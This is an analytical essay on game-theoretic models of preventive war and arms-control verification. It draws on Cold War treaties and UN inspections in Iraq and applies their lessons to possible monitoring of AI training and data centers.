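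Suppose a period is a year, the states value each year at 90% of the one before, and the watching state would lose 0.1 a year if its rival got the new weapons. A war destroys 0.4, but only once. An attack that stops the rival from rebuilding for three years preserves the old balance for four, because the rival then needs another year to arm. That is worth 0.34 today, less than the 0.4 lost to war, so the watching state tolerates the program. If the attack stopped the rival from rebuilding for four years, with everything else unchanged, it would be worth 0.41, and war would become possible.

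Once an attack is worthwhile, prolonging the disarmament it causes has the same mixed effect as lowering the attack's cost. Suppose the probability of detection is 0.5, the program costs 0.1, and the states respond only to current capabilities and the latest report. If an attack disarms the rival for four years, the rival builds 89% of the time it has the chance. The probability of war in a year when it has that chance is also 89%, and about 10% of wars are against a state that was not building. If the disarmament lasts nine years, the rival builds only 24% of the time and the probability of war falls slightly, to 82%, but 74% of wars are against a state that was not building.

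Debs and Monteiro prove the general result that more effective attacks widen the range of conditions under which war can happen, make war less frequent within that range, and increase the share of wars that are mistaken.

Attacks that disarm a rival for longer also make it harder to secure restraint with yearly concessions, because they avoid more of those concessions. In this example, such a bargain can hold if an attack disarms the rival for up to 17 years, but fails if the effect lasts longer. Inspectors' reports that showed how to do permanent damage could therefore strain an inspection agreement with side payments.

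### Knowing how far a program has got

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a state that has discovered a rival's program has nothing further to learn about it. The program will succeed in the next period unless an attack stops it. In their article on arms diffusion, Bas and Coe study a program whose chance of success rises over time, and to do so they leave out the choice of whether to build, which is central to Debs and Monteiro's game. The watching state already has the weapon, knows that its rival is trying to get it, and only has to decide when to act.

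To illustrate their decision rule, suppose the watching state has a 90% chance of winning a war today and a 50% chance once its rival is armed. War would cost each side 0.05 of the stake every year from then on, so attacking now is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 a year. If the watching state waits, its rival can concede at most the entire stake this year, so waiting gains at most 0.15. If the program succeeds in the meantime, the watching state's share falls to 0.55, which is 0.30 a year less than it would have had by fighting. With the same discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7 today. Waiting makes sense only while the chance of success within the year is below 0.15/2.7, or about 5.6%.

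A state that can see every step of its rival's program can leave the rival alone while success is clearly more than a year away, then attack just before the last step. Perfect knowledge of the program's timing therefore gives both sides years of peace, but it does not prevent the war, and the program never succeeds.

A watching state that cannot see the program has to guess how close it is to success. If it believes that success is equally likely in any of the next 30 years, its estimate for the coming year starts at 3.3% and passes 5.6% in the fourteenth year. By then, the rival has had a 43% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the estimate stays at 5% a year, below that level, the watching state never attacks. Secrecy about progress therefore delays war and may prevent it, but it also lets the balance of power shift. This is why Bas and Coe expect a state to conceal its progress even when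 everybody knows its goal.

Bas and Coe use the end of the American nuclear monopoly as an example. Truman knew in 1946 that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, and did nothing to stop it before the first Soviet test in 1949. They argue that American leaders held back in part because they expected the bomb to take much longer. Other accounts stress that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral qualms about starting one, so the case is suggestive at best.

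A state sometimes does better to reveal its program than to conceal it. If the program is going badly, inspectors can confirm this and prevent an attack by a rival that has begun to fear it is close to success. Bas and Coe note that a state making rapid progress would want to reveal it later, if at all. But if a government admitted inspectors only when progress was slow, its rival would soon learn to treat a refusal as a sign of rapid progress.

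### Better news and the decision to wait

In Bas and Coe's two-hurdle model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, the watching state attacks when it learns that the program has reached the second stage, or when it has gone too long without news.

The next table applies the model's rules to the program from the earlier example, which has a 30% chance each year of clearing the first hurdle and a 10% chance of clearing the second. In the model, the watching state chooses how patient to be, but the table fixes its patience to separate the effect of patience from the effect of better news. A premature war is one against a program still in the first stage.

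| Years without news before an attack | War, with a 10% yearly chance of news | Premature war, 10% | War, with a 50% yearly chance of news | Premature war, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 45% | 90% | 23% |
| 5 | 75% | 12% | 83% | 1% |
| No limit | 47% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

If the watching state learns that the program is stuck in the first stage, it can relax and restart its count of silent years, but if it learns that the program has reached the second stage, it attacks. For an impatient state, which would otherwise attack after two silent years, better information slightly reduces the chance of war because the reassurance slightly outweighs the added attacks. For a state with unlimited patience, better information raises the chance of war from 47% to 82%, because the state detects many second-stage programs that it would otherwise have missed.

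Better monitoring also tends to make the watching state more patient, since it expects news soon. A state that goes from two years of patience and rare news to five years and frequent news lowers its chance of war from 92% to 83% and almost never attacks prematurely. But Bas and Coe's simulations suggest that extra patience usually matters less than the greater chance of finding an advanced program. When news is frequent, the watching state seldom runs out of patience. In the table, going from five years of patience to no limit lowers the chance of war by 28 points when news is rare but by only one point when it is frequent.

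Targeting knowledge can make war more likely in Bas and Coe's model by lowering the cost of war. If that cost falls far enough, the watching state attacks sooner, which raises both the chance of war and the chance that it is premature. Where news is rare, cutting the time the state is willing to wait from five years to two would raise the chance of war from 75% to 92%. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a lower cost of war made war less frequent wherever it was already possible, because fear of attack discouraged building. Bas and Coe's investing state always continues without an agreement, so the threat of attack can't deter it. The harm from targeting knowledge therefore depends heavily on whether the investment can still be deterred, which is doubtful for much commercial AI.

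Small changes in cost have no effect in Bas and Coe's model. They think this is realistic, because a government that has decided to tolerate a program turns to other business until some time has passed or new intelligence arrives.

A rival state is also less willing to wait when a program is moving faster. A small increase in speed helps the program finish before an attack, but a large one generally makes the rival attack so much earlier that the program becomes less likely to succeed. If AI systems speed up AI research, as many developers expect, a rival that learns of it may decide it can't wait for better evidence.

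### Early warning and closing windows

Whether a warning gives a state time to wait depends on what the state will still be able to do later. Suppose it learns that a rival's program has a 60% chance of getting through its next phase. The state would lose 0.4 if the program succeeded and 0.2 if it attacked. If it can wait for the result and still attack before the weapons arrive, its expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so it waits. If the rival is about to move the work underground, out of reach of any attack, the expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the state attacks at once, even though there is a 40% chance that the program would have failed by itself.

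Early warning of a rival's AI program lets a state wait if it will still be able to attack later, but may start a war if that ability is about to disappear. How long an attack remains possible depends as much on whether the state can hit the program's facilities as on how fast the program advances. An inspector's report that the rival is building deep tunnels could therefore be more dangerous than a report that its researchers are doing well.

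Bas and Coe's data include cases in which the chance to attack seems to have been running out. They count a program as "nearing success" if the low end of the estimated time to a weapon is four years or less, and they rely mostly on American estimates because they have none from other potential attackers. They assume that nobody thought Iraq was near success before Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981, or Syria before Israel's strike in 2007, or Iran in the years when Iraq attacked the Bushehr reactor. None of the three had completed a suitable reactor. Bas and Coe's theory accounts for most encounters, but these attackers did not wait until a bomb was close. Israel argued that bombing Osiraq after it had gone into operation would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so an attack would have become too harmful years before Iraq had a weapon.

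New estimates can also reduce the pressure to attack. Bas and Coe's sources suggest that from 2003 to early 2005, the United States and Israel thought Iran was within four years of a weapon. Later in 2005, new developments apparently led American analysts to move their estimate later, to 2010 at the earliest. A state that had attacked because of the earlier estimate would have done so years before it needed to.

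The effect of an attack on a data center depends on its timing. Before the chips arrive, an attack destroys mostly concrete and electrical transformers. During a training run, it can destroy the hardware and perhaps the unfinished model. Once the developer has copied the trained model to servers elsewhere, destroying the data center no longer eliminates the model. An inspector who reports that a run will finish in six weeks has in effect told the rival how long it has to stop the run by attacking that site. The rival would know this deadline far more precisely than the consequences of missing it, because estimates of what a model will be able to do are so poor.

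Timing also affects whether the two sides can make a deal instead. In a later theory of nonproliferation agreements, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would otherwise occur. Knowledge that makes the threat of attack credible can therefore help diplomacy. Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when the rival believes the program is close to success, and unlikely in between. Sanctions can be enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one has to be more generous and is backed by the threat of immediate conflict. If the investing state expects a generous late offer, it will turn down the early one and keep building. Accurate news that a program is halfway along could then reach a government when it has the least chance of negotiating a stop.

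## Why proof of compliance can weaken the state that gives it

In the models so far, the investing state can't control how well its rival observes it, but real governments have a great deal of control because they can let inspectors into their data centers or keep them out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a theory on this choice. Arming is expensive, and two states could usually save the money by agreeing on the settlement that arming would bring about, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but this doesn't explain why states so often refuse the inspections that could remove that fear.

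### The choice to open up

In each period of Coe and Vaynman's game, the watching state either proposes a division of the stake or starts a conflict. The conflict can be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions, a coup plot or the watching state's own arms buildup. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because each is costly and protects the watching state's relative power. The investing state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then whether to invest in new weapons at a cost of k. An investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the investing state is open.

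Openness also changes what each side could expect from a conflict. Inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or note targets, and overflights may reveal weak units. Let WA(τ) be what a conflict is worth to the watching state when monitoring detects cheating with probability τ. Coe and Vaynman assume that as τ rises, WA never falls and the investing state's prospects in a conflict never improve. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also help a rival in a conflict.

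In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that without an agreement, the investing state arms and stays closed because opening up would only make it easier to defeat. It isn't trying to hide the program, since everybody in the model knows that it is arming.

In a "closed" agreement, the rival relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepts to monitor the investing state. In an "open" agreement, the investing state also admits inspectors or hands over information. A closed agreement exposes no secrets beyond those the investing state was already losing, but it works only if the rival's own intelligence is good enough.

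### Two requirements

An example with invented numbers illustrates what "good enough" means. Suppose the stake yields 10 a year and both states value each year at 90% of the one before, so the whole future is worth 100. A conflict today would give the watching state 60 and the investing state 35, and destroy the remaining 5. Once the investing state had its new weapons, a conflict would give it 60 and the watching state 35. Each year of work on the weapons costs 1.8 and has a 20% chance of success. Without an agreement, the states fight at once.

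An agreement would save the 5. The watching state must keep at least 60, so it can offer the investing state at most 40 for not arming. Suppose the watching state would detect half of all failed attempts. If the investing state cheats for a year, it has a 20% chance of getting 60, a 40% chance of a conflict that leaves it with 35, and a 40% chance of going unnoticed and keeping 40. The average is 42, which is worth 37.8 today, or 36 after subtracting the cost of the investment. Complying brings 40 next year, which is also worth 36 today. The two options are therefore equal at a 50% detection rate, and the investing state complies only if the rate is at least that high.

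Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. In symbols, with δ for the weight on the next period, it is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(WB(armed) − VB) − k.

S is the amount the agreement saves, which is 5 here. WB(armed) is what a conflict would be worth to the investing state once it has its new weapons, and VB is what that state gets if its rival catches and punishes it. The left side is the reward that cheating puts at risk, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

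An open state could also expel the inspectors and then arm. In the example, this gives it a 20% chance of 60 and an 80% chance of a conflict worth 35, which is worth 38 after subtracting the cost of the work. An agreement must therefore give the investing state at least 38, leaving at most 62 for the watching state. If the watching state learns so much from inspections that it would get more than 62 from a conflict, no division of the stake satisfies both sides. The security requirement is therefore that WA(τ) must not exceed 62.

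The table applies both requirements to five levels of access, under the assumption that whatever the watching state gains in a conflict, the investing state loses.

| Access | Chance of detection | Value of conflict to the watching state, mild trade-off | Deal possible? | Value of conflict, severe trade-off | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60 | no | 60 | no |
| Written declarations | 45% | 60.3 | no | 61.5 | no |
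| Scheduled visits | 60% | 60.8 | yes | 63 | no |
| Short-notice visits | 75% | 61.5 | yes | 66 | no |
| Any site at any time | 100% | 64 | no | 72 | no |

When the trade-off is mild, scheduled and short-notice visits both support an agreement, but unlimited access would destroy it. When the trade-off is severe, declarations are safe but miss too much cheating, and any kind of visit that catches enough of it makes an attack too attractive. The leaks also raise the detection rate that the agreement needs, from 50% to 54% for scheduled visits under the mild trade-off, because the watching state has to keep more and has less left to reward restraint.

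Debs and Monteiro's two-period game has no such upper limit on openness, because a complying state receives no concessions that its rival might fight to end. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the investing state must receive extra concessions for its restraint, and a rival that has learned enough about that state may prefer fighting to continuing those concessions.

### When hidden information causes war

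If openness had no effect on a conflict, WA would stay at 60 in every row of the table, and any access that caught at least half of all failed attempts would be enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible without the trade-off, however great the temptation to cheat, even if the investing state can arm quickly and its rival is slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, a broken agreement leaves both sides where they would have been without one, and until it breaks down they save the cost of arming and conflict.

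The proof depends on the watching state being able to react before the investing state has armed much. Suppose the new weapons in the example would bring the investing state 90 instead of 60. With one report a year, even perfect detection would not be enough, because a 20% chance of winning 90 before the report arrives is worth more than the reward for restraint. If reports came monthly and the cost and progress of the work were spread evenly over the year, a 16% chance of detection each month would be enough.

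When the trade-off between proving compliance and staying secure is severe, no level of openness achieves both. The watching state may intend to respect the agreement, but it cannot bind itself to ignore what its inspectors have learned. The investing state foresees this and refuses access, so the watching state cannot tell whether it is complying. The two states can then end up in an arms race or a war even though neither wanted to cheat.

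Coe and Vaynman's argument changes how to read Debs and Monteiro's result about hidden investment. They argue that a state can usually reveal its investment decision but hides it because its rival can't promise not to exploit what it would see. Hidden information still comes before the war, but a commitment problem explains why the information stays hidden. If they are right, better instruments will not bring peace unless the investing state also believes that inspection is safe.

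The paper's appendix extends the model to two states, each of which can arm and open up to inspection. An agreement is possible if the trade-off is mild for both, but no agreement can cover both if the trade-off is too severe for either one, even if the other worries little about revealing its secrets.

### What else inspectors would see

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits and how low it sets the limit. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and they produce nuclear material slowly, so inspectors can check a ban on production at a small number of sites. A ban on turning existing material into weapons would be harder to check, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases. Holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes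 less monitoring than holding it to zero, because one hidden bomb matters much less when the state is allowed a hundred.

How much inspections weaken a state also depends on what other secrets are kept at the inspected sites. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, where inspectors learn little that isn't already public, with a country whose army both owns the sites and protects the regime. Their extreme example of the latter is Iraq before 2003. An agreement between the United States and China might have a similar imbalance, because much more is public about the American buildout.

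### Battleships and bombers

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty but failed to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one from "one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but an excess that small hardly mattered. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors, and they held back construction of large warships until the mid-1930s.

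Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly. Governments could have checked limits on both, but only from inside the country being checked. The Allies had already done this in Germany after the First World War, and even the French, who tended to be strict, admitted that the supervision had worked.

Britain refused to accept the same treatment. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that the country could tolerate the shortage only as long as nobody else knew. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried that visits would show Japan too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

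The British fear does not fit the model perfectly, because ministers were partly worried about France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany and might have stopped believing it. With inspections, Britain would have lost France's trust as well as an advantage over an enemy. Still, the case shows that a state may have more to hide when it is weak than when it is strong, and that it may resist inspection without having broken any rule.

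### Missile silos and satellites

Both superpowers recognized the problem early. An American intelligence estimate of 1951 noted that more thorough inspection would make concealment harder for the Soviet Union but would also put more American secrets at risk. A Soviet disarmament proposal of 1959 described the same contradiction.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defenses, with inspections inside each country. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also disliked the inspections, because inspecting warhead production might have revealed how American missiles were meant to get past Soviet defenses. But they concluded that they could not verify the freeze without such inspections, and the proposal failed.

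The SALT I agreements of 1972 had similar aims and succeeded without inspectors. Satellites had become good enough for each side to count the other's missile silos and submarines. The negotiators limited launchers rather than the missiles themselves because satellites could detect only the launchers.

Coe and Vaynman treat the satellites as the decisive change, but they acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a numerical disadvantage, whereas by 1972 it had caught up in land-based missiles. Moscow might have rejected the 1964 freeze even with perfect satellites. The shift from missiles to launchers is better evidence for their theory, because the balance of forces does not explain it.

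### One factory gate

The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s come closest to a controlled comparison, since the same two states negotiated over the same weapons twice. The missiles were small and their launchers could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere".

The Soviet Union worried that inspections would expose the SS-25, a missile the treaty permitted. It built the SS-25 in the same plant as the SS-20, which the treaty would eliminate, so an inspector who opened every canister would have learned a great deal about both. American officials worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods once they realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights. Critics inside the American government called the inspection proposal "Fruit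 Loops" because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal plant, and the CIA wanted to drop inspections altogether.

In the second round, the United States asked for permanent access to only one Soviet production plant. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size, so the scanner could tell them apart without anyone opening the canister. Both sides understood that some violations could still go undetected. The United States accepted that risk, and the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

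Besides the scanner, another change was that Soviet political leaders had come to suspect their generals of protecting themselves more than the country. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were, and the politicians overruled him. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze later wrote that much of the resistance had served to hide inadequacies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the leadership decided that the trade-off had been mild all along. This fits the theory, but a change of leaders led to the new assessment, so the case does not cleanly separate the effect of military risk from that of politics.

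### Three inspections or seven

The attempt to ban all nuclear tests in the early 1960s failed over a difference of about four inspections a year. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the West wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Kennedy recalled in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had once asked for between twelve and twenty inspections a year. By April 1963 it was asking for seven, and Khrushchev had offered three. Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan told him in a joint letter that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

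A misunderstanding had made the gap harder to close. Soviet officials believed that in private conversations late in 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter was present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. American officials judged in a 1963 government paper that his main concern was military, because inspectors traveling through the country could identify targets for a strike on Soviet missiles. In July 1962 he had told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases. He also objected that a 30% cut in missiles could not be checked unless the other side knew the total. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson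 had the impression that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to find his missiles, but probably cared even more about hiding how weak he was.

Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable measure to stop inspectors from spying on their way to a site, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place. He also wrote that he would not let the arrangements become mixed up with a search for other information. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a promise is worth little, and Khrushchev saw it the same way. When Averell Harriman repeated the assurance in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev compared it to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that he suggested keeping somebody in the room with the cat, and that Khrushchev replied it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

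At the same meeting Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections and said he would not accept even one. The two sides then settled on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside, but left underground testing legal. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this outcome, since the governments dropped only the part of the ban that required access.

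The theory explains the numbers less well. The Soviet ceiling fell from three visits in January to none in July, though a trained inspector would have seen no more in July than in January. Perhaps Khrushchev no longer expected a complete ban and saw no reason to keep offering a concession to get one. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet offer of three visits and the American demand for seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from seismology. Negotiators who set a detection threshold for secret AI training would have to make the same kind of judgment.

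### Better sensors and better spies

Satellites made the 1972 missile limits possible, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) finds only partial support for the hope that newer technology will do the same for AI. Sensors that work from outside a country make agreements easier, because they widen the range of weapons a deal can cover without letting inspectors in. Cheap commercial satellites may even make inspections less dangerous, because a visit to a base reveals little if anyone can already buy pictures of it.

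A more powerful sensor can make an agreement harder to reach when it operates inside the inspected country. Vaynman argues that the host needs "demonstrable control," meaning a way to limit what the device collects and proof that the limit holds. The host can't stop a human inspector from looking around, but it knows what human eyes can do and can prepare for them. A drone can leave its agreed route and collect far more, and its owner would have to reveal how it works to prove that it won't.

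She considers AI the hardest case. Software that combines inspection data with satellite images and intercepted messages may reveal sensitive information from details the host thought harmless, so the host no longer knows what to hide. The monitoring state could try to show that its software looks only for violations, but the code may be one of its most valuable secrets, and even the developers may not be able to fully explain how the software reaches its conclusions. Daley adds that a rival can store the data and analyze it years later with better systems, so a government deciding what to disclose has to consider what future analysis could reveal.

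The third factor in Vaynman's analysis is concealment. Technology that helps a state hide violations forces its rival to demand more access, which makes the trade-off worse. Technology that hides only unrelated secrets makes inspections safer, but most methods probably hide both. She expects AI to make cooperative monitoring less likely overall, and thinks cameras and human inspectors may remain the standard tools because governments understand their risks.

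Her argument applies most strongly to proposals to verify AI agreements with AI. A system that could confirm from a few power readings that a data center hosted no forbidden training run might also be able to infer how often its owner started new experiments. Whether a device can report the first finding without revealing the second is an engineering question that better detection would not resolve.

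### Politics and the wish for superiority

Historians have often blamed the failures of arms control on domestic politics. Hawks in Washington demanded more verification than Moscow would accept, and the Senate would not ratify a treaty the hawks rejected. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks' demands were an obstacle only because inspections were dangerous. If openness had posed no danger, both governments could have accepted whatever monitoring the most suspicious faction wanted.

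This works against opponents who sincerely fear cheating, but less well against those who don't want an agreement on any terms, because they can always raise their demands. In the test-ban debate, opponents correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, but Daley notes that they chose the assumptions that made such cheating look easiest. Politics and the trade-off can also make each other worse. Fear of spying limits access, the limits leave doubts, and opponents use the doubts to demand access that the other side finds even more threatening.

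Other scholars point to the wish for superiority, since a government that believes it can win an arms race may see no reason to stop. Coe and Vaynman answer that even this government should prefer an agreement that gives it the better share without the expense of the race. But such an agreement is possible only if both sides expect the same winner. If each expects to win, neither will concede what the other demands, and even safe monitoring will not produce an agreement.

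The wish for superiority may be a greater obstacle in AI than it was with missiles. Daley expects limited monitoring to appeal to both sides when neither thinks a lead will last. If a lead could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to join, and outsiders could not tell whether it was refusing inspectors to keep its lead or because it feared attack.

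## What happened to nuclear programs under inspection

Iraq can support both arguments. The United States invaded in 2003 to end weapons programs that no longer existed, so more convincing inspections might have prevented the war. But Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years partly because it feared they were helping the United States overthrow its government, and American agencies had used the inspections to spy on it. Three questions matter for Iraq and for other nuclear programs that rivals attacked or considered attacking: what inspectors revealed, whether the rival already knew it, and whether the rival would have held back if it had known less.

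### Inspectors in Iraq from 1991 to 1998

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War but missed a large secret program. Its predictable schedule also helped Iraq plan, because an investing state can time its actions around visits it expects. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, Iraqi officials later admitted they had intended to divert their declared highly enriched uranium after the agency's regular check in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991.

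American intelligence had not found most of the program either. Planners began the 1991 air war with two nuclear targets, and inspectors later found more than twenty sites. The inspections followed a UN Security Council order that Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest.

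Iraq first tried to hide everything. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 1997 IAEA report on how Iraq stripped enrichment equipment from two sites and kept inspectors away from the places where it had hidden it. After a confrontation at Falluja, Iraq admitted to more, but it still denied the purpose of Al Atheer, where it had planned to develop and build a nuclear weapon. Coe and Vaynman note that most of the biological weapons program came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

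By December 1998, IAEA inspectors had pieced together a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear program and dismantled it, according to a later IAEA report that the Acronym Institute reproduces. No war had done that, but few outsiders could be sure the agency had, because Iraq had lied so often and was still turning inspectors away from certain buildings.

### The cameras and the target list

UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, they began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM did not know this, and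 one inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

UNSCOM's leaders did approve a separate eavesdropping operation. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, learned from American and UN officials that inspectors carried commercial scanners to pick up coded radio messages from the units hiding weapons, and passed the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, pointed out that the men who hid the weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could hardly study the concealment without studying his protection.

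American officials confirmed the second operation. The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker because it comes from government documents and anonymous employees. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who had led UNSCOM, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found any antennas. But the CIA, the Pentagon and the White House declined to repeat their earlier denials when Gellman asked.

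In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after it stopped cooperating with UNSCOM. The defense analyst William Arkin obtained the target list and described it in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999). Of 100 targets, 49 belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of guard battalions. Another 35 were air defenses, and only 13 were connected to chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to plan its visits became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. In 1991 the United States had bombed two installations connected with Saddam's protection. In 1998 such installations made up a fifth of the list, which also included some regime offices the Americans had not known about in 1991.

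This is the clearest known case of inspectors supplying targeting knowledge. UNSCOM's cameras also covered all the suspected missile plants, and the commission had cataloged the machines that Iraq could not replace. But the target list contained no suspected chemical or biological production plants. The Arms Control Association reported Secretary of Defense William Cohen's explanation that some of these buildings also housed civilian work. Arkin's sources said instead that planners could not identify the weapons sites with enough certainty. If they were right, the United States had learned more from seven years of inspections about where Saddam's bodyguards were than about where his weapons were, as one would expect if most of the weapons were gone.

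The bombing would probably have happened without this knowledge, because Washington wanted to punish Iraq for defying the inspectors, but it would have hit fewer of the offices that kept Saddam in power. The leak certainly helped end the inspections. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and for the next four years the IAEA had to rely on satellite images and other outside sources. The former UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter told Weiner that the United States had killed UNSCOM with this attack. By using the inspections to choose targets, it had lost its best means of learning whether Iraq was rearming.

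### Full access, then an invasion

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, under the threat of war. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes 237 nuclear inspections at 148 locations in less than four months, most of them unannounced. Iraq gave immediate access to every site the agency asked to inspect, including presidential compounds and private homes. It also handed over a list of 430 key technical staff and their current workplaces, which would have helped anyone planning to kill or recruit them.

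The agency found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Iraq's industry had decayed, and fewer than a third of the engineers who had developed its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, still worked for the successor company. Documents about uranium purchases from Niger were forged. Extensive checks found no sign that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for anything except rockets.

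The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on March 7, 2003 that inspectors had found no plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program after three months of intrusive inspections. At the same meeting, Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said he needed months rather than years to resolve the remaining issues, according to the United Nations. The inspections stopped ten days later, and the invasion began on March 20. The IAEA acknowledged that it had not had time to finish its assessment.

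### Competing explanations of the 2003 war

Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that the war fits their theory of hidden investment. The United States expected an Iraqi bomb to shift power greatly and an invasion to bring few losses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it no longer trusted its intelligence agencies to spot a threat in time, so it demanded proof of disarmament that Iraq could not give. North Korea did have a nuclear program, but the United States did not attack it because North Korean artillery could have done terrible damage to an American ally. North Korea's program was also the easier of the two to detect, so the comparison supports their emphasis on the losses expected from war.

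In Coe and Vaynman's reading, Iraq could have proved that it had disarmed but thought doing so was too dangerous. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam slept in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq was protecting the regime.

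Iraq's behavior in 2002 complicates this account, because it opened its palaces to inspectors and was invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman could answer that invasion had become a greater danger to Saddam than spies, and that four months of access is far less than the permanent, blanket inspection they have in mind. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country thoroughly after the invasion at modest cost. But that group worked under an American occupation, so its search is little evidence that a sovereign government could have granted the same access and survived.

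Political scientist David Lake blames the Iraq War on misperception. Replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, he argues that there was little uncertainty because the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons. He adds that Saddam had kept his position vague to deter Iran and a potentially rebellious Shiite majority, and that the administration greatly underestimated the cost of war because it ignored the cost of governing Iraq after victory. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam had been speaking to several audiences for more than a decade without an invasion. Spaniel, another contributor to the debate, argues that imperfect information cannot explain the war because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it began.

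How far a clean inspection report should reassure a government depends heavily on what the government believed at the start. The numbers here are invented, but suppose a government is 90% sure that Iraq has revived its nuclear program and thinks that four months of inspections have a 70% chance of exposing it. By Bayes' rule, a clean report should lower its estimate to 73%. If several more months raised the chance of exposure to 95%, a clean report should lower the estimate to 31%. A government that started out 99% sure would still be at 97% after the shorter inspection and 83% after the longer one. If either government thought an Iraqi bomb would harm it five times as much as an invasion would, it would attack at any estimate above 20%, and all four of these estimates are higher than that.

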